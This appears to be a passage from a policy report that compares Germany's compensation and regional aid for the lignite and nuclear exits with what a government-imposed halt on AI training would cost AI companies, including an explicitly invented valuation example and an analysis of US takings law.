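| Central Germany | €2.8 billion | €5.2 billion | about 2,400 | €3.3 million |
| All three | €14 billion | €26 billion | about 20,400 | €2.0 million |

If a lignite worker costs an employer €80,000 a year, €2 million would pay for 25 years of work. The state could therefore have guaranteed every lignite worker's wages until retirement for much less than €40 billion. The compensation for RWE and LEAG is about €0.2 million per direct job.

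The ratio is a misleading measure of generosity, because about 60,000 jobs depended on lignite, counting those at suppliers and at the local businesses where workers spend their wages. The aid comes to about €0.7 million for each of these jobs.

The aid also has a wider purpose than replacing coal jobs. *Strukturstärkung in der sächsischen Braunkohleregion* (Marquardt and von Proff, 2025), a talk on Saxony's own evaluation, gives the law's two aims as evening out differences in economic strength and securing employment. Lusatia's economic problems began long before the coal exit. Its lignite industry employed around 80,000 people at the end of the 1980s and shed most of them after reunification. Lusatia and parts of Central Germany would face serious difficulties even without the exit, mainly because their working-age population is shrinking, according to *Gutachten zu Kohlemilliarden* (2025),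 a press release from IWH, one of the two research institutes that evaluate the programme.

Central Germany gets the most aid per lignite job because it has very few of these jobs for a region of about two million people. This makes little sense if the aim is to replace coal jobs, but more sense if the aim is to strengthen whole regional economies.

Lost output may be a better yardstick. *Kohleausstiegsförderung* (Holtemöller, Schmidt and Titze, 2025) summarises a simulation of each regional economy with and without the coal exit, assuming no aid. In the simulation, the exit reduced output by about 2.3% in Lusatia, 1.4% in the Rhineland and 0.5% in Central Germany. Lusatia has about 1.2 million people. If they produce roughly €30,000 each a year, 2.3% of their output is about €0.8 billion a year. Lusatia's €17.2 billion in aid, spread over 19 years, is a similar amount, about €0.9 billion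 a year.

The aid is about as large as the loss it is supposed to offset, at least in Lusatia. The comparison is rough because the loss will build up as plants close and continue after the aid ends, and because a new railway or laboratory may raise output by more or less than it costs.

### The allowance for older workers

The closure law provides an adjustment allowance (*Anpassungsgeld*) for older workers in lignite mines and coal-fired power stations. Those who are at least 58 when they lose their jobs because of the exit can get it for up to five years, until they can draw a pension. The scheme covers job losses up to the end of 2043. The allowance is based on the pension the worker has already earned, and the state can also offset the deductions for retiring early.

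The authorities approved 3,575 applications between 2021 and the end of October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg* (2026). If every recipient drew €2,000 a month for the full five years, the total would be about €430 million, less than a tenth of the budget. Applications should rise, since all of LEAG's closures under the contract and RWE's last ones are still to come.

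The age limit could become a problem if plants close early. For example, a worker might turn 58 in 2033 at a plant that the law lets run until 2035. The worker qualifies if the plant closes on time, but gets nothing if high carbon prices close it in 2031, when the worker is 56. Left party members of parliament raised a similar concern in November 2026 in *Soziale Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg* (Böttger, Wissler et al., 2026), asking whether the rules still fit now that coal plants run much less than in 2020. They also complained that the government had missed both legal deadlines, in August 2022 and August 2026, for reviewing the exit's social effects.

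The allowance is probably the best-targeted part of the package because it goes only to people who lose a coal job. But it also pays experienced workers to stop working in regions that are short of them.

### How much Germany has spent, and on what

According to Holtemöller and colleagues, governments had paid out about €2.2 billion of the regional aid, or 5.5% of the total, by the end of 2024. If they had spread the budget evenly over the years, they would have paid out €10.8 billion by then.

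Payments are speeding up. The total paid rose from €0.66 billion at the end of 2022 to €1.6 billion in mid-2024. But at the late-2024 pace of about €1.2 billion a year, it would reach only €19 billion by 2038. To use the full budget, governments would have to spend about €2.8 billion every year from 2025 on.

They have committed much more than they have spent. By the end of 2024 they had earmarked €24.8 billion for specific projects. IWH breaks down €20.4 billion of this, leaving out new federal offices, administrative costs and some smaller items:

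| Use | Approved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | €7.7 billion | 37% |
| Transport links | €7.6 billion | 37% |
| Business sites | €1.6 billion | 8% |
| Health | €1.4 billion | 7% |
| Education | €1.2 billion | 6% |
| Culture | €0.6 billion | 3% |
| Climate and sustainability | €0.3 billion | 2% |
| Community projects | €0.05 billion | under 1% |

The federal government has agreed to 29 rail and five road projects costing €7.2 billion. Another €2.5 billion is for two new research centres, one for astrophysics in Görlitz and one for sustainable chemistry in Delitzsch and Merseburg. Most of the health money is for a new medical university in Cottbus.

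Five of the many eligible districts (Cottbus, Görlitz, Düren, Aachen and Nordsachsen) account for about 57% of the approved money. Money goes where people apply for it and can use it. Holtemöller and colleagues don't object to this, because they think it should go where it has the most effect rather than to every district equally.

### Whether the aid has raised jobs or incomes

IWH and a second institute, RWI, are evaluating the programme for the economy ministry from 2022 to 2026. They collect data on individual projects, track regional indicators such as wages, unemployment and tax revenue, and combine case studies with economic models. In their November 2025 report, they had found no effects except from a few projects that were already well advanced. Many measures had not started or had only just begun, according to the full report, *Begleitende Evaluierung des Investitionsgesetzes Kohleregionen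 (InvKG) und des STARK-Bundesprogramms* (Brachert, Dehio and colleagues, 2025).

The coal regions have mostly done fairly well since 2019, though unevenly. Wages and economic strength rose faster than average in Brandenburg's part of Lusatia and Saxony's part of Central Germany. Saxony's part of Lusatia did worse on jobs. Unemployment rose in all three regions, manufacturing shrank and young adults kept leaving. Too little aid has been paid out to attribute any of these changes to it.

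Torsten Schmidt of RWI still thinks the programme has the right design, because studies elsewhere usually find that transport and research investment raises growth and employment. That is reasonable, but the results depend on what kind of railway or institute is built and where. Earlier EU aid had less encouraging results in seven coal regions, which received about €12.5 billion from 2014 to 2020. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU's regional development fund had directly created few jobs there compared with the number of unemployed. However, the auditors counted direct jobs, while the case for the German programme depends mostly on indirect effects that take much longer.

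In April, IWH's *Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden* (2026) announced a free public database on aid to coal regions, though at launch its figures stopped at the end of 2024. The database covers whole regions rather than individual projects, so it can't show whether a particular project was worth the money.

### Projects that have little to do with coal

Critics say that much of the aid goes to projects unrelated to coal. Examples include an astrophysics centre and a centre for artificial intelligence in public health research in Wildau, which is legally part of the Lusatian coal region but lies just outside Berlin. The states have also proposed 67 tourism projects worth €614 million.

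The federal government replies that a joint committee with the states checks whether each federal project helps with structural change and must approve it unanimously. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because the states on the committee want the money for their own regions.

A better defence is that a region losing its main industry needs other sources of income, which don't have to resemble the old one. Projects should be judged by whether they will bring lasting jobs or investment that the region wouldn't otherwise have had. The astrophysics centre might do so if it attracts technology companies to Görlitz. The centre in Wildau seems less likely to, because the area around Berlin can attract such employers without help.

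### Slow spending

Wirtschaftsregion Lausitz (2025), the development agency for Brandenburg's part of Lusatia, argues that low payments are misleading. It said that €1.7 billion in grants had already been assigned to projects, more than the €1.4 billion available in the first funding period. It added that €6.2 billion of the €6.7 billion for federal projects in its area was reserved, and that big infrastructure projects take time.

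That answer is convincing for Lusatia, where the last plants can run until 2038, but less so for the Rhineland, where RWE is due to stop burning lignite in 2030 although the aid runs to 2038. By the end of 2024, projects under way accounted for only 19% of North Rhine-Westphalia's grant budget for the first period, compared with 91% in Saxony. Across all three regions, the states had completed 16 grant projects, worth €18.5 million.

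The first period ends on 31 December 2026. The federal government and the states have agreed to allow up to three more years to settle the bills for projects begun by then. Berger reports in *Bund ändert Förderrichtlinien fürs Rheinische Revier* that the government loosened the rules for the Rhineland again in June 2026 to allow more time to look for investors. These changes make states less likely to rush into bad projects to meet a deadline, but they also mean that some of the help will arrive after the plants have closed.

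### Too few workers rather than too few jobs

Mass unemployment was the main fear when the government designed the programme, but a shortage of workers now seems to be the more pressing problem. Employers in the coal regions take much longer to fill vacancies than before 2020, and many areas have fewer applicants for each training place. The shortage has also affected the federal programme, with a government-funded centre for synthetic fuels in Lusatia employing 33 people in May 2025, about half its target of 61. The government blamed a lack of suitable workers.

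Jobs can stay vacant longer even as unemployment rises if the people out of work lack the skills employers want. Jobs are shifting towards specialists and experts, while skilled trades are declining. IWH and RWI therefore recommend spending more on schools, training, childcare and attracting skilled workers from abroad. So far education has received only 6% of the approved money.

The federal government points to its training programme, which started in June 2024 and supports apprenticeships in fields such as nursing, construction and mechatronics. The programme is sensible but small compared with the billions for research centres. Those centres may worsen the labour shortage at first by hiring people away from local companies, but they could help in the long run if they persuade young people to stay or attract new residents.

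### Why nuclear towns got so little

Parliament passed no comparable aid law for towns that lost nuclear plants. Places such as Biblis and Philippsburg lost a major employer and a large source of local business tax, but the 2021 settlement paid only the companies.

The most obvious explanation is that nuclear jobs were less concentrated. Germany's 17 reactors stood at 12 sites, mostly in prosperous parts of the west, and a plant typically employed several hundred people. Dismantling a plant takes a decade or more, so many workers kept their jobs for years after their plant closed. A lignite region can lose thousands of jobs in mines and power stations within a small area, and a mine needs far fewer people once digging stops.

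Coal regions were also better represented in negotiations over the coal exit than nuclear plant towns were in the nuclear one. The Coal Commission's official name was the Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment, so regional aid was part of its job from the start. Its members included trade unionists and people from the coal regions, and two of its four chairs were former premiers of Brandenburg and Saxony. The ethics commission that advised on the nuclear exit in 2011 had only about eight weeks to do its work. Its members included the head of the mining and energy union, but nobody represented the plant towns.

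Elections probably influenced the coal aid too. The cabinet approved the aid bill on 28 August 2019, four days before state elections in Brandenburg and Saxony in which the far-right AfD was expected to do well. In 2011, by contrast, the federal government was under political pressure and wanted to show that it was closing reactors quickly. The Greens won their first state premiership, in Baden-Württemberg, following an election held just over two weeks after the Fukushima accident began.

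Hard coal helps in comparing these explanations because the same commission and law covered it, but its plants are scattered across the country, much like the nuclear ones. Hard coal sites got less than 3% of the aid, and the simulations suggest that the coal exit will hardly affect their economies. The concentration of jobs seems to explain most of the difference in the amount of aid. The commission and the timing probably explain why hard coal towns got any aid when nuclear towns got none.

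## What a halt to AI training would strand, measured by the German methods

A lignite unit that may no longer burn lignite is worth little unless its owner can convert it. A training halt would leave AI companies better off than the owners of such units, because the chips that train models can also run existing ones for customers (inference). Applying the German methods to AI therefore requires measuring the difference between what the equipment earns in training and what it could earn in its next best use.

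Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published its accounts in October 2026 for a planned stock market listing. Other developers disclose less, and their positions may differ.

### How much computing a halt would affect

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic used a larger share for R&D. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

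Only a small part of R&D computing goes to the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share of R&D computing costs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If final runs still made up about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, they took up only about 5% of its total computing.

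A halt on training above a set computing limit would stop the final training runs and perhaps the largest experiments. Companies could legally keep using most of their chips, but they would probably cut many smaller experiments too, since the main reason to run them is to improve the next big model. The affected share of OpenAI's computing could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so a government would have to define the halt precisely before anyone could estimate its cost.

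### What each asset would lose

| Asset | What a halt takes away | What use remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Training the largest models | Inference, smaller models, other computing |
| Data-centre buildings | Some of the expected demand | Almost any kind of computing |
| Power contracts | Some of the expected demand | Inference, or resale where power is scarce |
| Leases and cloud contracts | Part of the reason for signing them | Inference or subletting, with rent still due |
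| Model weights | Successors and unfinished models | Selling access to finished models |
| Specialist staff | Work on large training runs | Making existing models cheaper and more useful |
| Share values | Profits expected from future models | Profits from existing models |

Equipment accounts for most of a data centre's cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost.

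The equipment also ages fastest. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI chips lose value quickly as more efficient ones replace them, while the building can stay useful after a slump. He wants regulators to distinguish between reusable infrastructure and assets whose value depends on one developer, one model design or one very optimistic forecast. The distinction would also help in a halt, because only the assets that aren't reusable are likely to lose most of their value.

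Whether a halt would strand a power contract depends on the data centre's location. Marciniak reports that the grid in parts of West London was so full that some housing developers were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Other users there would readily take over a data centre's connection. At a remote site with plenty of power, the company might have to keep paying for electricity that nobody else wants.

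Leases determine who bears the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. After a halt, a developer might have to keep paying for leased machines it can't fully use, while the owner loses nothing.

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations by November 2026, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September, and the last obligations run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Tully counted $630 billion in October and found that 70% of it was non-cancellable. A halt would strand only the part of the rent that the capacity could no longer earn back, which is far less than these sums because Anthropic could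 still use the computing for customers or perhaps sublet it.

Some contracts are much easier to leave. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX, which also develops AI models, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice after a halt, it would owe about $3.75 billion for those 90 days, and SpaceX would then have to find another customer.

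Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A halt would leave existing weights intact and might make them more valuable, since no rival could release anything much better. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. With fewer new models, such cuts might be smaller. But the advantage would fade if the halt covered only one country, because freely downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

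The main direct loss is the unfinished model. A company can save it and resume training later, but after a long halt it might prefer to start again with better methods. Book value would probably not include this loss. Anthropic treats computing as an operating expense, so most of what it spends on training a model is never recorded as an asset.

Companies don't own their staff, so the German methods count only the cost of keeping or dismissing them. During a halt, many researchers could work on making existing models cheaper to run. Those who specialise in very large training runs would have less to do, and some might move to a country without a halt and be difficult to rehire.

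Share values could fall by far more than the equipment is worth. Tully reports that investors expected Anthropic to list at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, more than 500 times its annualized adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026. They were clearly paying for future models. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

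None of the German payments covered a fall in share prices. A share price already reflects the profit investors expect from the company's assets, so compensating for both the fall in price and the lost profits would pay for the same loss twice.

### What halted chips could earn

The best evidence that owners can reuse training hardware is that a competitor, Anthropic, was willing to pay SpaceX a lot to use machines SpaceX had built for itself. SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II site when it agreed to rent Anthropic capacity there and at the original Colossus. The agreement for the original site gave Anthropic over 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 chips for both training and inference, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026).

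Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, so much of the computing goes into running the model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's software for moving work between four families of chips took years to build. A company without such software would find it harder to reuse its chips.

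Demand for spare capacity was strong in 2026, and anyone with an idle cluster in the third quarter could probably have rented it out at a good price. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that quarter, and its amended prospectus says this cost "significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

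But those prices come from a market in which everyone can train. A halt would free training capacity at many companies at once. Moving all R&D computing to inference would have doubled OpenAI's inference capacity in 2025 and roughly tripled Anthropic's in early 2026. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply, so customers would probably absorb much of the extra capacity, but only at lower prices.

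The big developers' share of the market limits this effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Even so, the effect on prices could be much larger than the small correction in Germany's estimate for RWE. That correction reduced the estimated loss, whereas cheaper inference would increase the loss for the owner of a halted cluster.

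### An invented example

Suppose a company buys a cluster for $10 billion. At Epoch AI's price for a typical data centre, this pays for about 260 megawatts, somewhat less than SpaceX's original Colossus site. The company writes the cluster down evenly over five years, which seems a reasonable guess at its useful life because Anthropic has signed computing leases of that length. Forlini reports that those leases are worth $125.2 billion before interest.

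The government halts training after two years. The cluster would have earned $3 billion a year from training after running costs, and now earns $1.8 billion a year from inference, its best permitted use. These figures are invented.

The company loses $1.2 billion a year for the remaining three years. If the money arrives at the end of each year, the net present value of the loss at a discount rate of 7.5% is:

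1.2 / 1.075 + 1.2 / 1.075² + 1.2 / 1.075³ = about $3.1 billion

After two annual write-downs of $2 billion, the cluster has a book value of $6 billion. But the company still has the machines, and three years of income from running inference on them is worth about $4.7 billion at the same discount rate, so the loss is $1.3 billion.

| Yardstick | German example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book value, ignoring reuse | RWE's two newest units | $6.0 billion |
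| Book value minus reuse value | None of the payments | $1.3 billion |
| Forgone profit | RWE and LEAG | $3.1 billion |
| Cost recovery plus a 7.5% return | The 2002 nuclear volumes, roughly | $0.65 billion |
| Frustrated investment | Spending after the 2010 nuclear extension | $0.5 billion (assumed) |
| Added closure costs | Replanning the lignite mines | $0.4 billion (assumed) |
| Amortised plant with notice | The Commission's view of RWE's old units | Zero |

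The company expected three more years of training to be worth $7.8 billion, on equipment with a book value of $6 billion. Forgone profit is therefore $1.8 billion higher than book value minus reuse value.

The $0.5 billion of frustrated investment might be the cost of an extra hall, built after parliament passed a law promising that the company could train there. The other $9.5 billion doesn't count as frustrated investment, even if the company spent it recently. The $0.4 billion of closure costs could include penalties for cancelled orders and the cost of adapting the cluster's network to inference.

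Adding closure costs to forgone profit brings the loss to $3.5 billion. Frustrated investment isn't added to this total, because the forgone profit would have had to pay for that spending anyway.

Under the amortisation test, the company is clearly owed nothing if it gets three years' notice. A government might argue that it is owed nothing even without notice, because it earns $6 billion in the first two years and $5.4 billion in the next three. It therefore recovers its $10 billion and makes another $1.4 billion, a return of about 5% a year. But by the standard of the 2002 nuclear law, the company should also make an adequate profit. If an adequate return is 7.5% a year, the company is owed about $0.65 billion at the time of the halt.

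A one-year halt would cost less, about $1.1 billion in forgone profit plus the cost of switching the cluster back to training. Unlike the owner of the Biblis reactors, the company could recover little of the lost profit later, because newer chips would by then outperform its own.

### How fragile the results are

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the two rows where training earnings change from year to year, they are still $3 billion in the first year after the halt.

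| Assumption | Forgone profit | Book value minus reuse value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | $3.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $3.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Discount rate of 15% | $2.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Training earnings grow 50% a year | $7.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Training earnings fall 20% a year | $1.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Inference earns $1.2 billion a year | $4.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
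| Inference earns $2.4 billion a year | $1.6 billion | Zero |

Of the measures, forgone profit is the most sensitive to assumptions, especially about how fast training earnings grow. If those earnings doubled every year, forgone profit would be about $13 billion, more than the cluster cost. The discount rate matters much less than it did for lignite, because the cluster has only three years left, while Germany's first estimate for RWE ran until 2061.

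High growth rates are easy to defend with recent evidence. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. But growth is very uneven. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Four quarters at the first rate would multiply revenue by 35, and four at the second by less than five. Neither rate should be extrapolated for long, but a company and a government could use real figures to support very different forecasts.

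The valuation date would matter as much as it did for RWE. According to Tully, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned about $1.70, based on its revenue of $17 billion and Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion in computing costs. A valuation made at the end of 2025 could have shown no lost profit.

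The market might also have ended the training boom without a halt. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, cites two estimates of the yearly revenue needed to justify the industry's investment: $650 billion from J.P. Morgan and $2 trillion from the consultancy Bain. He proposes turning data centres stranded by a crash into a public cloud. If a crash would have left the invented cluster earning no more from training than from inference after one year, the halt caused only $1.1 billion of the loss.

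The telecoms boom shows how quickly investment can fall. Capital spending by listed American telecoms companies fell from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, Marciniak notes. But AI companies already have large revenues, and many of the biggest investors are very profitable. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. If so, using a single counterfactual for every company would be a mistake, and someone would have to judge which businesses would have survived without a halt.

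### Nobody can sell the output of an untrained model at a market price

Germany could use electricity futures to price RWE's lost sales, but an AI company has no comparable market for its future models. Buyers don't know what an untrained model will be able to do, when it will be ready or how good its rivals will be.

Anthropic's sales contracts are a poor substitute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. That is less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic could also fulfil most of these contracts with existing models, so their value is not a good measure of what a halt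 would cost it.

Unlike a power station, which sells electricity by the megawatt-hour, a training cluster sells nothing directly. It produces a model that earns money later on other machines, and those earnings also depend on the company's researchers, data and sales staff. The share that belongs to the cluster is largely a matter of opinion, and the $3 billion in the invented example rests on an assumed share.

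The nuclear settlement avoided a similar problem by using E.ON's running reactors as a benchmark. A halt that covered every large developer would leave no competitor to use this way. A foreign company outside the halt might be a substitute, but its costs and customers could be very different.

Share prices would not reliably measure the loss on existing equipment. A government could measure how far a company's shares fell when the halt was announced, but the fall would also include profits investors had hoped for in the 2040s. It would also depend on the compensation investors expected. If they were confident of full compensation, the measured loss might be close to zero.

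Rents are more useful, because if the cluster's owner rents it to a developer, the rent is a market price for training capacity. The government could compare the average rent in the year before the halt with what the owner earns in each year afterwards, and pay the difference. This would be similar to the LEAG formula, and the government wouldn't have to forecast inference prices. It would still have to assume how rents would have changed without the halt, and the payment wouldn't measure what the developer hoped to earn from its next model.

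### Most AI hardware is not yet paid off

Most of RWE's lignite units were at least 50 years old, while AI chips are much newer. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If it had always grown at that rate, about 60% of all AI computing power ever sold would be less than a year old, and 84% less than two years old.

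Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so OpenAI added more than three-quarters of that capacity in 2025. Loans also finance much of the industry's equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's expansion.

A government that chose book value because it was the cheap option for coal could therefore be choosing the most expensive one for AI. RWE's oldest units had a book value of zero, although their forgone profit ran into billions. The hypothetical AI cluster's book value is almost twice its forgone profit if the government ignores reuse.

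AI hardware also loses its book value much faster than a power station, so even short notice greatly reduces the loss. One year's notice cuts the hypothetical cluster's forgone profit at the start of the halt from $3.1 billion to $2.2 billion, and its book value minus reuse value from $1.3 billion to $0.8 billion. Two years' notice cuts them to $1.1 billion and $0.3 billion.

This works only for chips that the company already owns when it learns of the halt. If it keeps buying more, it will always have some that are nearly new. Notice also helps less with buildings and long contracts. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls after 2030, and the last ones will run longer than several generations of chips.

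## Whether the German case supports compensating AI companies for a halt

The German methods can put a figure on what a training halt would cost AI companies, but they don't show that a government should pay it. Anyone who cites Germany as a reason to compensate AI companies is relying on four premises:

1. The companies would have a legal claim, or at least one strong enough to be worth settling.
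2. Paying them would make them cooperate.
3. Some government could afford to pay.
4. The halt would last long enough to be worth the money.

### What counts as a taking in the United States

American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so American law matters most. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. No court has applied the clause to a halt on AI training. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how courts might apply it to laws that force AI developers to disclose secrets, and much of the explanation also applies to a halt.

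An owner's claim is strongest when the government physically takes its property. In 2015 the US Supreme Court confirmed that this applies to movable goods as well as land, in a case about raisins that growers had to set aside for the government. A government that confiscated AI chips would therefore normally have to pay for them. But most proposals leave the chips with their owners. *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence, would restrict their use by requiring chip factories and large buyers to register and accept inspections, and buyers to get permission to resell, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests restricting use by building limits into the hardware itself.

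A regulation can also be a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. A training halt would rarely go that far, because the chips can still run existing models. The rule also may not cover chips. In a 1992 case about beachfront land, the US Supreme Court said that owners of movable property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

A broader ban could bring developers much closer to a total loss. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is the capacity to automate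 AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. If a court applied the ban to those models, developers could not legally keep them, and the weights would be worthless to them.

Most other claims would fall under the Penn Central test, which comes from a 1978 case about an office tower above a New York railway station. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and how closely the government's action resembles an outright seizure.

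AI companies would probably struggle to show a large enough loss to win compensation. The hypothetical cluster in the previous section loses 40% of its yearly earnings when it switches from training to inference. In 1887 the US Supreme Court refused to compensate a Kansas brewer after the state's alcohol ban cut his brewery's value by about three-quarters. A temporary halt would be even harder to challenge. In 2002 the court ruled that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, even though some owners could build nothing during that time.

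The closest American precedent is probably the government's Second World War order that closed gold mines from 1942 to 1945 so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The owners sued, but in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. An AI company could answer that courts give governments unusual freedom in wartime.

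The government could also argue that it was protecting the public. The Kansas brewer lost because the court held that banning a harmful use of property does not count as taking it. Musser adds that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. But in the 1992 case the court said that when land loses all its value, the government can't avoid paying just by declaring the use harmful. If courts apply this total-loss rule to AI models at all, the defence would be stronger for a limit on training new models than for a ban on possessing existing ones.

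### Trade secrets and the claims procedure

The way a government enforces a halt might give companies a stronger claim to compensation than the halt itself. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets, because copyright and patents protect little of what goes into a model.

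Confidential inspections should lead to few compensation claims, but mandatory publication might lead to more. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to spend perhaps 25% of their computing on safety research and to publish the code and results, with some exceptions. A company forced to reveal valuable methods could have a claim even if the limit on training did not give it one.

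Companies are already making this kind of argument. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires disclosures about training data. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secrets. The case went to appeal.

A halt law should say where companies can take their claims. Musser contrasts two cases on this point. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent disputes over value to arbitration first. In a case about tobacco formulas, an appeals court struck down a whole Massachusetts law because it provided no way to compensate the companies. An arbitration procedure would let the halt continue while the companies and the government argued about money, as Germany's reactors stayed closed during the nuclear lawsuits.

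All this assumes that the halt is lawful. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make companies slow down. A commenter on its proposals objected that no existing law explicitly mentions training runs, and that the Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 that the president could not use an emergency-powers law to impose peacetime tariffs. This is a serious problem for a halt without Congress, because a president who ordered one could lose in court, as the state of Hesse did over Biblis.

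### Would AI companies do better under German law?

German law also distinguishes between taking property and restricting its use, and German courts would probably reject most of the same claims. The main difference is that German law also protects specific spending that a law encouraged, such as the $0.5 billion hall in the invented example. A company would struggle to claim for one hall on a $10 billion site under the Penn Central test, because American courts usually look at the effect on the whole property.

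If a company did win compensation in the United States, it would normally receive the market value of what the government took, with no separate payment for lost business profits. Germany used a more generous measure for lignite.

Foreign owners of data centres might also be able to bring claims under investment treaties, as Vattenfall did against Germany. Under many recent treaties, rules that protect the public and treat all owners alike rarely count as expropriation, so a halt of that kind would be fairly safe from expropriation claims. The countries behind an international halt could also agree to exclude investment treaty claims over it.

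### When AI investors should have expected a halt

American and German courts both consider what an investor could reasonably expect. AI investors have had many warnings, but which of them should count is debatable.

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months, and for a government moratorium if companies refused, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office also cites past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their safeguards fell short.

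A Senate bill from September 2025, summarised by Congress.wiki, called for options to control superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026). In July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research, the think tank IFP reports.

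The choice of date matters a lot because the industry has grown so fast. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of all AI computing power sold by early December 2026 that was sold after each event. The estimates assume that sales grew 2.5-fold every year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

| Possible date of notice | Event | Computing power sold later |
| --- | --- | --- |
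| March 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause | 97% |
| September 2025 | Bill mentioning nationalisation | 66% |
| March 2026 | Bill to stop data-centre construction | 47% |
| July 2026 | Letter from AI company employees | 30% |
| September 2026 | Bill to ban superintelligence | 21% |

If the open letter counts as notice, companies bought almost every chip now in use betting that there would be no halt. If only the September 2026 bill counts, they bought most of those chips before they had notice. The difference is smaller in dollars, because computing power used to cost more per unit.

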